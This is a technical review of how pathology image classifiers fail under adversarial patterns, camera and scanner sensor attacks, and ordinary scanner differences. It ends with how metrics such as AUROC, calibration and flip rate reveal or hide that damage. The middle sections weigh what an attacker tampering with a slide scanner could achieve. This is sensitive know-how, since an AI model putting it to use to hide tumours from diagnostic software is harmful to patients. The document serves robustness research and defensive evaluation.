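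As a control, the researchers added random noise with the same limit of 20 levels, and accuracy barely changed in any of the models, so nearly all of the harm came from the arrangement of the pixels. Under high contrast, the harmful pattern shows a grid that matches the small squares a transformer divides the image into, along with dark specks that resemble scattered cell nuclei. The researchers think the specks mislead the models because all of them have learned to rely on nuclei.

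### Does the damage always reach the slide?

Wang and colleagues argue that any slide-level model that depends on damaged tile features "will inevitably degrade". They support this with a test of SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers typed questions about a whole slide. They designed a new pattern for CONCH, SlideChat's feature extractor, and added it to the slide's tiles before extracting the features.

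SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. This drop is small compared with the collapse on individual tiles, even though the attacker knew the extractor and altered tiles across the whole slide. Accuracy fell further on two questions about breast cancer. It fell from 79.3% to 60.6% for oestrogen receptors, which help doctors decide whether hormone treatment is likely to work, and from 70.4% to 61.2% for progesterone receptors. Accuracy on the other questions must have fallen by less than the overall 5.1 points, on average.

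Even the oestrogen result is hard to interpret. Of the breast cancer slides that Liu and colleagues used, 77% were positive for oestrogen receptors. If SlideChat's test slides had a similar mix, always answering "positive" would have been correct nearly as often as SlideChat was on unaltered slides. In that case, the pattern might have changed the model's default answer more than its ability to identify receptor status from the tissue.

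As the attention-pooling formula showed, damage to the features need not change the prediction. If the pattern moves every tile's feature vector by the same amount Δh and leaves the attention weights alone, then

change in slide logit = uᵀΔh

Here u is again the predictor's learned weights, so the change in the logit depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size. If a feature vector has 1,024 numbers, a movement in a random direction typically changes the logit by only about 1/32 (one over the square root of 1,024) as much as a movement of the same size along u.

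In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, the vectors did more than shift in one direction. The vectors of different tissue types, which had formed separate groups, collapsed into a single tight cluster. If that happened to every tile of every slide, a cancer classifier would receive nearly the same input each time and could do little better than guess. Its performance could drop far more than SlideChat's did.

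"Inevitably" is therefore too strong, but SlideChat's small drop doesn't prove that aggregation protects a cancer classifier. SlideChat's accuracy had limited room to fall, and it isn't a multiple-instance classifier with a cancer threshold. Liu and colleagues found both very large and very small drops with far smaller alterations. Altering one tile lowered TITAN's performance by 57 points on lymph nodes and CHIEF's by less than 2 points on three of the other tasks.

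### What someone attacking a sensor could copy

The attackers in these experiments had very different amounts of knowledge and control.

| Experiment | Knowledge of the AI model | Knowledge of the image | Control over the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | All parameters, or only the answers in one method | The tiles themselves | Less than one brightness level, pixel by pixel |
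| Yao | All parameters | The tiles and their attention weights | About 3 levels, pixel by pixel, in chosen tiles |
| Liu and colleagues | Extractor and aggregator | The whole slide | A few levels, pixel by pixel, in one random tile |
| Wang and colleagues, universal pattern | One foundation model, not necessarily the target | None | Up to 20 levels, in a fixed pattern of pixels |
| Ren and colleagues, hiding tumours | None needed to make the stripes | Which tiles contained cancer | Visible stripes |

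In a scanner attack, the universal pattern is the most worrying because it doesn't depend on the patient's slide or on access to the hospital's model. But it would be hard to reproduce, because its fine grid would have to survive the scanner's own processing and then line up with tiles whose positions the attacker doesn't control.

Ren and colleagues had more control over a camera than anyone before them, but not this much. They could inject only strongly saturated colours, and either a coloured pattern or a black-and-white one, but not both at once. They note that finer colour control would require precise modulation of individual pixels, which takes highly advanced equipment.

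So someone attacking the sensor with today's methods can't expect the results that Liu's or Wang's team achieved. But the random-noise test doesn't show that coarse interference is harmless, because every pixel changed independently, and averaging removes such noise far better than it removes a stripe.

The foundation models that Wang and colleagues attacked first divide the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. If each of the 196 pixels in a square changes by a random amount between −20 and +20 levels, the square's average brightness typically changes by 0.8 of a level. A stripe that brightens the whole square by 20 levels raises the average by 20, about 24 times as much. The interference in digital CCD cameras was also two to five times stronger than the random noise.

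Stripes don't necessarily do 24 times the harm, because developers often vary the brightness of images during training, so a model may have learned to ignore a moderate change. But the random-noise test only shows that the models tolerate grain. GhostShot is still the experiment closest to the coarse case, and its interference did mislead the classifier.

Attackers may also have options between crude stripes and perfect control. Smoothing an image removed most of the effect of Wang and colleagues' original pattern, but they designed another that still worked after smoothing. Harmful patterns therefore don't have to consist entirely of the finest details.

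*CamPI*, a paper from 2026, applies this idea to the camera itself by injecting signals through its power supply, which produces stripes that can be controlled in some detail. It also simulates the stripes so that a computer can search for the most misleading pattern the camera will record. An attacker who used this approach on a slide scanner wouldn't need to control every pixel, but would need a similar scanner to practise on and a way to feed a signal into the target scanner's power supply.

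## What ordinary scanner differences and image faults do to the same models

Slide scanners change how tissue looks even when nobody interferes with them. Two machines can record the same nucleus in different shades of purple because their lamps, sensors and software differ, and a worn part or a software update can change the images from a single machine. These differences enter the image during capture, as sensor-level manipulation would.

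### The same slide on several scanners

Researchers can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same glass slide on several machines. The tissue and the stain stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from how the slide was scanned.

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners from four manufacturers. They took ten regions, each 0.8 millimetres wide, from every slide and aligned the five scans of each region. A network trained on images from only two of the scanners then marked each pixel as cancer, connective tissue around the cancer, or background. The researchers compared its markings using the Dice score, which is 100 when two outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

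The average score across all ten pairs of scanners was 84.9, and the lowest was 75.6. The network scored 80.0 against human annotations on a separate test set, so its markings could differ between scanners about as much as they differed from the human annotations.

These differences are easy to overlook. When the researchers plotted all the images together, the scanners overlapped heavily because variation between tissues hid the variation between scanners. The scanners separated clearly only when they compared each image with its counterpart from one reference scanner. Even then, the two Leica models had similar averages and spreads of pixel colour, but ResNet50's feature vectors separated them. A feature extractor can therefore respond to a scanner difference that a simple colour check would miss.

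To reduce the disagreement, Ryu and colleagues gave the network a restyled copy of each training image and penalised it for marking the copy differently from the original. In the best version, average agreement rose to 90.3 and agreement for the worst pair to 85.4, while the score against human annotations rose to 82.1. Too large a penalty made the results worse, because the network could keep it low with markings that were consistent but useless.

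Models that classify whole slides have a similar problem. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and kept 224 for testing. Their multiple-instance models predicted whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, information that helps doctors choose a drug. This is harder than finding cancer, and AUROC was only 0.73 to 0.82 with the five foundation models they tried.

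For each specimen, Carloni and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the six logits by the absolute value of their average. With mean pooling, this ratio averaged between 0.32 for H-Optimus-0 and 0.45 for Prov-GigaPath. If a specimen has an average logit of 1 and a ratio of 0.4, its logits typically lie between 0.6 and 1.4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.65 and 0.80, so the predicted class is the same at both ends. But the ratio becomes very large when the average logit is close to 0, so it can't show how many specimens changed class, and the paper doesn't report that number.

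The ratio also depended on the aggregator. With features from H-Optimus-0, it was 0.25 for attention pooling, 0.32 for mean pooling and 0.34 for the newer SlotMIL. All three had an AUROC of about 0.82 or 0.83, so accuracy alone would not have shown which was most consistent.

The researchers then added a training step, ScanGen, that makes features from the same specimen more alike across scanners and features from different specimens on the same scanner less alike. Using 54 specimens, it reduced disagreement by between 8% and 69%, depending on the foundation model, and slightly raised AUROC for all five. Variety among the training scanners mattered, as the worst-performing combinations most often included the two similar Leica models.

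*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports a comparable result on a much larger scale, with 27,042 slides and eight foundation models. Training that discouraged sensitivity to technical differences also made predictions more accurate, so some of the scanner information that models use evidently doesn't help them.

### Stable rankings, shifting scores

A change of scanner can make a classifier misclassify many slides while barely changing its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives cancer slides scores from 0.6 to 0.9 and cancer-free slides scores from 0.2 to 0.4. If another scanner lowers every score by 0.2, each cancer slide still scores higher than each cancer-free slide, and AUROC remains 1. But the cancer slides now score from 0.4 to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 misses some of them.

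*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shift in breast cancer. The researchers scanned slides from 384 patients on five machines and tested 14 feature extractors on tasks such as grading the tumour. AUROC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities changed. None of the extractors was reliably robust, and larger or newer ones were not consistently better.

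Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners for Robust Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Cancer Diagnosis*, measured how such a shift can affect a diagnosis. They trained classifiers on 3,651 prostate biopsies from a single scanner in Sweden and tested them on 1,161 biopsies from three hospitals that each used a different scanner model. They then repeated the training and testing with corrected colours.

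The correction uses a slide with patches of dyed material whose true colours the manufacturer has measured. The laboratory scans this slide, and software compares the recorded colours with the true ones to calculate the correction for that scanner. The method needs no tissue images or diagnoses, and it does not correct differences in staining.

The largest test set, from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, had 860 biopsies, 251 of which contained cancer. Ji and colleagues tested two systems on it. One used older networks trained specifically on prostate tissue, and the other combined the foundation model UNI with attention pooling. The counts below were calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

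| System and images | Cancers missed (of 251) | False alarms (of 609) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate networks, original colours | 121 | 2 |
| Prostate networks, corrected colours | 24 | 25 |
| UNI with attention, original colours | 8 | 201 |
| UNI with attention, corrected colours | 22 | 93 |

The prostate networks missed almost half of the cancers when the slides had their original colours. Yet their AUROC was 0.982, slightly higher than the 0.976 with corrected colours. They ranked the biopsies very well in both cases, but their scores with the original colours were too low for a threshold that the researchers had set on slides from another hospital.

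While the other system missed cancers, UNI reported too many on the same slides from the same scanner. It raised a false alarm on a third of the cancer-free biopsies. The correction removed more than half of these false alarms, but UNI then missed 14 more cancers.

The correction had mixed effects in the other test sets. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, it raised the prostate networks' agreement with a pathologist's cancer grades from 0.354 to 0.738, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. UNI's agreement rose only from 0.739 to 0.760, which could be random variation. In the smallest test set, 72 biopsies from Aarhus, the correction made little difference to either system's grading.

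Ji and colleagues retrained the classifiers on corrected images, so the gains don't come only from correcting the test slides. Richard Salmon, one of Ji's co-authors, heads the company that makes the calibration slide. However, a colour-matching network unrelated to that product gave a similar recovery at Stavanger, where the prostate networks then missed only 8 cancers and raised 72 false alarms. This supports the conclusion that colour was the main problem there.

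Poorly chosen colour correction can make a model miss more cancers. A standard method that estimates the stain colours from each slide increased the number missed at Stavanger from 121 to 156. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for another prostate system, includes a further test of physical calibration.

### When features identify the hospital

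Hospitals use different scanners, and their laboratories cut and stain tissue differently. Together, these differences leave a recognisable signature in the images. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, investigated how strongly this signature affects 20 foundation models. Their benchmark, PathoROB, contains about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue.

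Simple classifiers could identify which hospital a tile came from using its feature vector, with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study. A cancer predictor could ignore this information, so its presence isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers therefore also measured whether tiles with similar features tend to share the same biology or come from the same hospital.

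For each tile, they find the tiles with the most similar feature vectors. They count the neighbours of the same class from another hospital (SO) and the neighbours of another class from the same hospital (OS), then calculate

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

The index counts only neighbours that match in either biology or hospital, but not both. It is 1 when all of them match in biology and 0 when all of them match in hospital.

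All 20 models showed weaknesses. Phikon-v2 grouped lymph-node tiles mainly by hospital, while Virchow2 grouped them mainly by whether they contained tumour. Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as did models trained on both images and text. One classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal.

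The index can't replace a test that varies only the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports results for both. In the scanner test, a program had to compare feature vectors to match a tile from one scanner with the same tissue among 256 tiles from another scanner.

| Foundation model | Robustness index | Correct matches between scanners |
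|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 85.8% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 93.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 97.8% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 75.8% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 85.4% |

Virchow2 has the highest index but matched tissue between scanners less often than UNI2-h. Virchow also has a good index but matched tissue least often. A model that is robust to differences between hospitals may still be sensitive to changes in how the image is captured.

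The researchers then fine-tuned these and two other models on images of the same tissue made with several scanners and stains. The index rose to between 0.84 and 0.91, and correct matches rose to at least 99%, including with scanners left out of the training. AUROC on slide-level tasks also rose for every model. The new index values are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used a similar method to raise the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

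Most of these results concern single tiles. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hospital's signature also affects whole slides. They varied how closely diagnosis was tied to hospital in the training sets, from no relation to each hospital supplying only one of the two diagnoses. In the latter case, a model could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. The test slides always had a balanced mix.

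Accuracy generally fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger. With attention pooling, balanced accuracy on CAMELYON16 (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, averaged here over all levels of the link) ranged from 55% for the worst foundation model to 79% for the best. Guessing gives 50%. Part of the poor performance may be due to the small training sets rather than the shortcut. Attention pooling did slightly better than TransMIL for five of the six foundation models. A statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical pattern from the features didn't solve the problem and made results worse in 34 of 48 comparisons.

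A capture fault might therefore also cause a wrong answer without hiding any of the tumour. If a classifier has learned that slides from one hospital are usually benign, a fault that makes a cancerous slide resemble that hospital's images could lower the slide's cancer score. None of these studies tested this.

Slide-level cancer detection can remain accurate under less extreme conditions. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested ten foundation models on slides from hospitals and scanners that the classifiers hadn't trained on. The models still performed well at detecting whether a whole slide contained a tumour, but were less accurate at classifying the tissue in individual tiles. Detecting a tumour somewhere on a slide is probably easier, particularly when the tumour is large enough to appear in many tiles.

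### Blur, noise and compression

Few studies measure how blur, noise or compression of known severity affects the prediction for a whole slide. *HERO* (2026), which introduces a pathology foundation model, notes that current robustness evaluations work at the tile level. No published test appears to measure how slide-level accuracy changes as stitching faults get worse.

Carloni and colleagues made one comparison that is close to a test of blur. They scanned the specimens on the same Leica scanner at 40× and at 20× magnification, and the 20× scan loses fine detail across the whole image. The disagreement between the two predictions was 0.12 to 0.17 on their scale, roughly a third of the disagreement between scanners. At least for this task, losing detail evenly across a slide mattered less than changing the scanner, but a badly focused scan could lose much more detail than a 20× scan does.

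Tests with graded image faults exist for other kinds of microscopy. *PHOEBI* (2026) simulated seven faults at three severities in images of bacteria and compared three methods of identifying the species from image features. The listed losses depended heavily on the method, ranging from 12 to 35 points for sensor noise, 5 to 33 for JPEG compression and 1 to 8 for poor focus. Uneven lighting caused losses of at most 2 points with a built-in correction, but without it one method lost nearly 14 points when the edges of the image were darker than the centre.

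Random noise barely affected the tissue tiles that Wang and colleagues tested, so stained tissue may respond differently from bacteria. The bacterial results justify testing noise and compression on slides, but they can't be used to estimate the damage.

Colour correction would leave many of these faults in place. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) converted prostate tiles to greyscale and found that a classifier could still identify each tile's source slide from the tile's feature vector alone. The features evidently contain traces of texture or compression as well as colour.

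Research collections may also underrepresent bad scans, because the people who assemble them repeat any scan that obviously failed. *The PAR dataset* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) provides scans of 339 prostate slides from three scanners. Staff rescanned slides by hand when automatic focusing failed, which makes the collection more useful for comparing scanners but removes images that would show how a focusing failure affects a classifier.

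### How accidents differ from attacks

The Stavanger result resembles one possible attack, in which interference lasts for the whole scan and changes every tile in a similar way. It came from an ordinary scanner and real biopsies, without a pattern placed over the tumour. But the colours shifted smoothly, whereas camera experiments have mainly produced stripes, bands and coloured strips. Nobody has shown that interference could cause a similar colour shift in a slide scanner.

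An attacker who managed this would still have difficulty controlling the result. At Stavanger, the original colours made one system miss cancers and the other raise false alarms. Someone who wanted to hide a tumour would therefore need to know how the hospital's classifier responds, because the fault could instead make it more likely to flag the cancer.

An attacker's one advantage over chance is being able to search for the most harmful fault. With a similar scanner and a copy of the classifier, they could try many faults and keep the worst. Manufacturers design scanners to produce good images, and the experiments record the disagreement that remains. Even so, the worst of the ten scanner pairs in SCORPION fell 24 points short of perfect agreement, compared with 15 on average.

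Training that makes a model robust to ordinary scanner differences may not help against such a fault. Ryu and colleagues trained their basic network with random blur and noise, but its markings still differed between scanners. Training on several scanners exposes a model to several versions of normal colour, but probably not to strong stripes.

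## Which measurements reveal the damage

Whether a test on corrupted slides finds the damage depends heavily on what the researchers measure. At Stavanger, the prostate networks missed almost half of the cancers despite an AUROC of 0.982, so they would have passed a robustness test that reported only AUROC.

### One fault, several verdicts

A hypothetical test set has 100 cancer slides and 100 cancer-free slides, and a model classifies a slide as cancer when its logit is above 0. On good scans, 90 of the cancer slides have a logit of +1, the other 10 have −1, and all the cancer-free slides have −3. A fault then lowers every logit by 1.5. The cancer slides now have logits of −0.5 or −2.5 and the cancer-free slides have −4.5, so the model classifies every slide as cancer-free.

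The usual measures use four counts. True positives (TP) are cancer slides the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are cancer slides it misses. True negatives (TN) are cancer-free slides it clears, and false positives (FP) are cancer-free slides it flags.

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The table gives the results for this test set and for a more realistic one, where the same logits occur in the same proportions but only 50 of 1,000 slides contain cancer. Calibration error and flip rate are explained below.

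| Measure | 100 cancers in 200 slides | 50 cancers in 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% → 50% | 99.5% → 95% |
| Sensitivity | 90% → 0% | 90% → 0% |
| Specificity | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| AUROC | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| F1 | 0.95 → 0 | 0.95 → 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.18 → 0.32 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Flip rate | 45% | 4.5% |

When cancer is rare, accuracy stays high even if the classifier misses every cancer. If it misses all 50 cancers in 1,000 cases, it can still get the other 950 right and be 95% accurate. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, similarly warns that a model that puts every patient in the majority class has high accuracy but no clinical value.

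This fault shows up fully in sensitivity and not at all in specificity. A fault that raised every logit by 4 would do the opposite, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. A test therefore has to report both, at a threshold the developers fixed beforehand. If they chose a new threshold on the corrupted slides, the results wouldn't show the damage, because a threshold of −3 separates the two groups perfectly.

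### What AUROC and F1 leave out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as its formula shows:

AUROC = (number of pairs in which the cancer slide scores higher) / (number of pairs)

Ties count as half. Subtracting 1.5 from every logit changes no pair, so AUROC can't change either.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) do not consider AUROC misleading, but agree that it measures only part of a model's performance. Here it is useful alongside sensitivity. If sensitivity falls but AUROC doesn't, the scores have shifted, and adjusting the threshold might repair the damage. If AUROC falls too, the model separates cancerous from healthy slides less well, and no threshold will restore its performance.

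*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) separated these two kinds of loss. The researchers trained small networks to imitate foundation models at recognising dividing cells, then tested them on images from a scanner not used in training. Imitation raised the AUROC of one small network, ResNet-18, from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the foundation model. Its F1 changed by between −0.007 and +0.013, which could be chance. Adding a single constant to all the logits of one version raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762. A constant can't change the ranking, so that part of the loss came entirely from a shift in the scores. The test used images of single cells, and nobody has separated the two losses for a corrupted whole slide.

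F1 revealed the damage in that study because the researchers kept the threshold fixed. However, it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A model that finds 90 of 100 cancers without a false alarm has an F1 of 0.947. One that finds all 100 with 11 false alarms has 0.948, although most patients would much prefer the second model. F1 also leaves out the cancer-free slides that the model classifies correctly. Of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. A model can get a higher F1 by giving incorrect probabilities, and F1 is neither purely statistical nor weighted by the harm each kind of error causes.

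### Probabilities that no longer mean what they say

A model is well calibrated if, among the slides to which it gives a 20% probability of cancer, about 20% do contain cancer. To measure this, researchers sort the slides into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. They then average the gaps between prediction and reality:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of slides in bin b, N is the total, o_b is the share of the bin's slides that contain cancer, and p_b is their average predicted probability. A perfect model scores 0.

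Calibration can get much worse when images come from a new source. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that classifiers of blood cell images had a calibration error of 0.004 on images from the source they were trained on, and 0.35 on average on images from other sources. An error of 0.35 means that the predicted probabilities were typically wrong by 35 percentage points.

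But calibration error can also improve while a model gets worse. In the invented set of 1,000 slides, it falls from 0.06 to 0.03 as the model goes from finding 90% of the cancers to finding none. The fault lowers the predicted probability of cancer on the 950 cancer-free slides from 4.7% to 1.1%, which is closer to the truth, and this outweighs the much larger error on the 50 cancer slides.

Adding up the model's predicted probabilities gives an expected number of cancers to compare with the true number, which is 50 among the 1,000 slides. The total is about 79 on good scans and about 28 on corrupted scans, so the model goes from overestimating cancer to underestimating it. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend plotting the predicted probabilities separately for patients with and without the disease. Such a plot would show the probabilities falling in both groups, which no single number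 in the table shows.

Calibration results also vary between training runs, so a single trained model is weak evidence that a defence works. In *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift* (de Souza, 2026), a method meant to make a dividing-cell detector less sensitive to the source of the image did not consistently improve calibration across three series of runs.

### Scanning the same slide twice

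The flip rate compares the model's answer on a good scan, y_i, with its answer on a corrupted scan of the same slide, y′_i:

flip rate = (number of slides with y_i ≠ y′_i) / N

The flip rate is the share of slides whose classification changes between two scans, and a hospital can calculate it without knowing any diagnoses. If ten slides flip from right to wrong and another ten flip from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate counts all twenty. However, it doesn't distinguish a correction from a new mistake, and a cancer that the model misses on both scans counts as stable. It also has to be compared with the flip rate between ordinary scans, because two scans of the same slide are never identical and some slides near the threshold will flip without any corruption.

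Rare disease makes flips look unimportant here too. In the set of 1,000 slides, the clean and corrupted answers agree on 95.5% of slides. Thiringer and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of five scanners by using Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented example it is −0.02, because two sets of answers that are nearly all "cancer-free" would agree about 95.6% of the time by chance.

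Using the same slides for both measurements also reduces the number of slides needed. Some cancers are harder to find than others, so two separate groups of slides will differ even without any corruption. Comparing each slide with itself removes that difference, and only the slides whose answers change carry information about the fault.

Suppose corruption lowers sensitivity from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, a study with separate groups needs about 690 cancer slides in each group, or nearly 1,400 in total. A paired study, which scans each slide twice, needs about 220 cancer slides if 6% of them go from found to missed and 1% go from missed to found, which gives the same five-point drop.

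The standard calculation is McNemar's test, which uses only the slides that changed:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of slides that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. If the fault had no effect on accuracy, the two would be about equal. In a set of 220 slides, b = 13 and c = 2 give a value of 8.1, well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

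Gao and colleagues used a more flexible method, the paired bootstrap. They drew 20,000 random samples of the images, allowing repeats, and compared all the methods on each sample. The spread of the differences between methods shows how uncertain those differences are. They also resampled the training runs, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result. Whole-slide tests should resample patients or slides, not tiles. Tiles from the same slide look alike, so treating ten thousand of them as independent would make the result seem far more certain than it is.

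Even paired tests need enough cancerous slides to give a precise estimate. The CAMELYON16 test set has 49, so each one accounts for about two percentage points of sensitivity. If none of their 49 classifications flipped, the true flip rate for such slides could still be as high as about 6%.

### Small tumours and the direction of errors

Sensitivity averaged over all cancers can hide a failure that affects only small tumours. For example, a test set might contain 80 slides with large tumours and 20 with small ones. The model detects all the large tumours with or without the fault, but it detects 16 of the small ones on good scans and only 4 on corrupted scans. Sensitivity for small tumours therefore falls from 80% to 20%, while overall sensitivity falls from 96% to 84%, which a manufacturer might call tolerable.

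A large tumour fills many tiles, so a local fault is likely to leave some of them intact, whereas a small deposit may lie entirely under one stripe. When Yuan and colleagues hid most of each lymph-node slide, sensitivity for small metastases fell to 7%. Pathologists would also benefit most from the software on small tumours, because these are the easiest to overlook by eye. A test set made up mostly of large tumours can therefore make a fragile model look robust.

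Whether the errors are missed cancers or false alarms matters just as much. At Stavanger, colour correction raised UNI's accuracy from 76% to 87%, but UNI also missed 14 more cancers. Reporting only accuracy would hide those additional missed cancers. Whether the correction helped overall depends on how harmful each type of error is, and Van Calster and colleagues note that missing a disease is typically the more serious mistake.

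They recommend net benefit for this, a measure that subtracts false alarms from correct detections after weighting them by their harm:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the probability at which doctors would act. At a threshold of 10%, one correct detection is worth nine false alarms. The threshold should come from medical judgement, so net benefit gives a clear answer only if doctors can agree on how many false alarms they would accept. Since they often can't, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds.

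### Why an image can look good and still be harmful

Engineers often describe image damage by comparing the pixels before and after. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between pixel values:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and higher values mean more similar images. If a fault brightens an entire slide image by 20 levels, the mean squared error (MSE) is 400 and the PSNR is 22 decibels. If a fault instead changes only the 2% of the image that contains the tumour, but by 100 levels, the MSE is 200 and the PSNR is 25 decibels. The second image scores better even though the fault may have erased its only evidence of cancer.

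PSNR also doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. Shuffling them among the pixels would leave the average squared difference, and therefore PSNR, unchanged. Yet the arrangement caused nearly all the harm in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Structural similarity (SSIM) is closer to human vision. It compares two images, x and y, in small windows and averages the results:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

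In each window, μ is the average brightness, σ² measures the contrast and σ_xy measures how closely the two patterns follow each other. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If a fault brightens pale tissue evenly from 200 to 220, SSIM stays above 0.99 because the pattern hasn't changed. A smooth colour shift could therefore score high and still push a classifier's logits across the threshold. Averaging over windows also hides local damage. If SSIM is 0 in the 2% of the image that contains the tumour and 1 everywhere else, the image scores 0.98.

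*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared measures of image damage with the success of attacks on seven image classifiers. It tested seven attack methods at five strengths on four medical image collections, including one of colorectal tissue tiles, for 3,500 combinations in total. Attack success was almost unrelated to image damage. Its correlation was −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with the overall size of the change, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Making the attack 16 times stronger raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 79.0% against convolutional networks that the attacker had no access to.

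This is weaker evidence than the number of combinations suggests. The researchers used networks trained on everyday photographs and didn't retrain them on the medical images. They also counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, which may include images the network would have misclassified anyway. A network that guesses among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time before any attack, so a stronger attack can add little to the measured success rate. The flip rate avoids this problem by comparing each answer with the network's answer on the clean image.

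Attack strength matters when everything else stays the same. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tests, ResNet50's AUROC fell steadily as one kind of attack got stronger. The better argument against PSNR and SSIM is the arithmetic above, which doesn't depend on what the networks in any one experiment had learned. Both scores are still useful for describing how severe a simulated fault is or checking that it resembles a real one, but they can't show that a fault is harmless to the diagnosis.

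### How far the features move

A more direct approach is to measure how much the fault changes what the aggregator receives. Cosine distance compares the feature vectors from the clean and corrupted scans, h and h′:

d = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖h‖ is the length of vector h. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

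The cosine distance between the original and altered vectors is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the prediction changed. Suppose a vector has two numbers, (1, 10), and the predictor uses the first as the logit and ignores the second. If a fault changes the vector to (−0.5, 10), the distance is only 0.011, but the logit drops below 0 and the model misses the cancer. If the fault changes it to (1, 2) instead, the distance is 0.066, but the prediction stays the same. Cosine distance also ignores length, so doubling every number in a vector gives a distance of 0 even though it may change the logit.

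Thiringer and colleagues averaged the features of all a slide's tiles before comparing scanners. Averaging suits scanner differences, which affect the whole slide, but it would dilute a local fault. Damage to 60 of 40,000 tiles hardly changes the average, so a test for sensor faults should also report the distances for individual tiles.

A raw distance also needs a scale. A drift of 0.02 between scanners is small if slides from different patients are usually 0.5 apart, but serious if they are usually 0.03 apart. Thiringer and colleagues therefore also measured the distances between patients on each scanner. Without this comparison, an extractor that gives every slide nearly the same vector could look robust, because its drift between scanners would be tiny, even though it would barely separate cancerous from healthy tissue. Another of their tests avoids the problem of scale by finding, for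 each slide on one scanner, the most similar vector from another scanner and checking whether it belongs to the same patient.

Feature drift can reveal damage that hasn't yet changed any of the classifier's predictions, and measuring it doesn't require diagnostic labels. Kömen and colleagues measured robustness separately in the features and in the model's output, since neither measurement can replace the other.

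### Can attention maps serve as an alarm?

To measure how much an attention map changes, researchers can treat the weights as a probability distribution over the tiles. Ye and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to track changes in attention during training, and the same formula can compare a clean scan with a corrupted one:

JSD = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(a′ ‖ m), where m = (a + a′) / 2

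KL(a ‖ m) = Σ_k a_k ln(a_k / m_k)

Here a and a′ are the two sets of attention weights. The JSD is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if no tile has nonzero weight in both. The scans have to line up so that each tile covers the same tissue in both.

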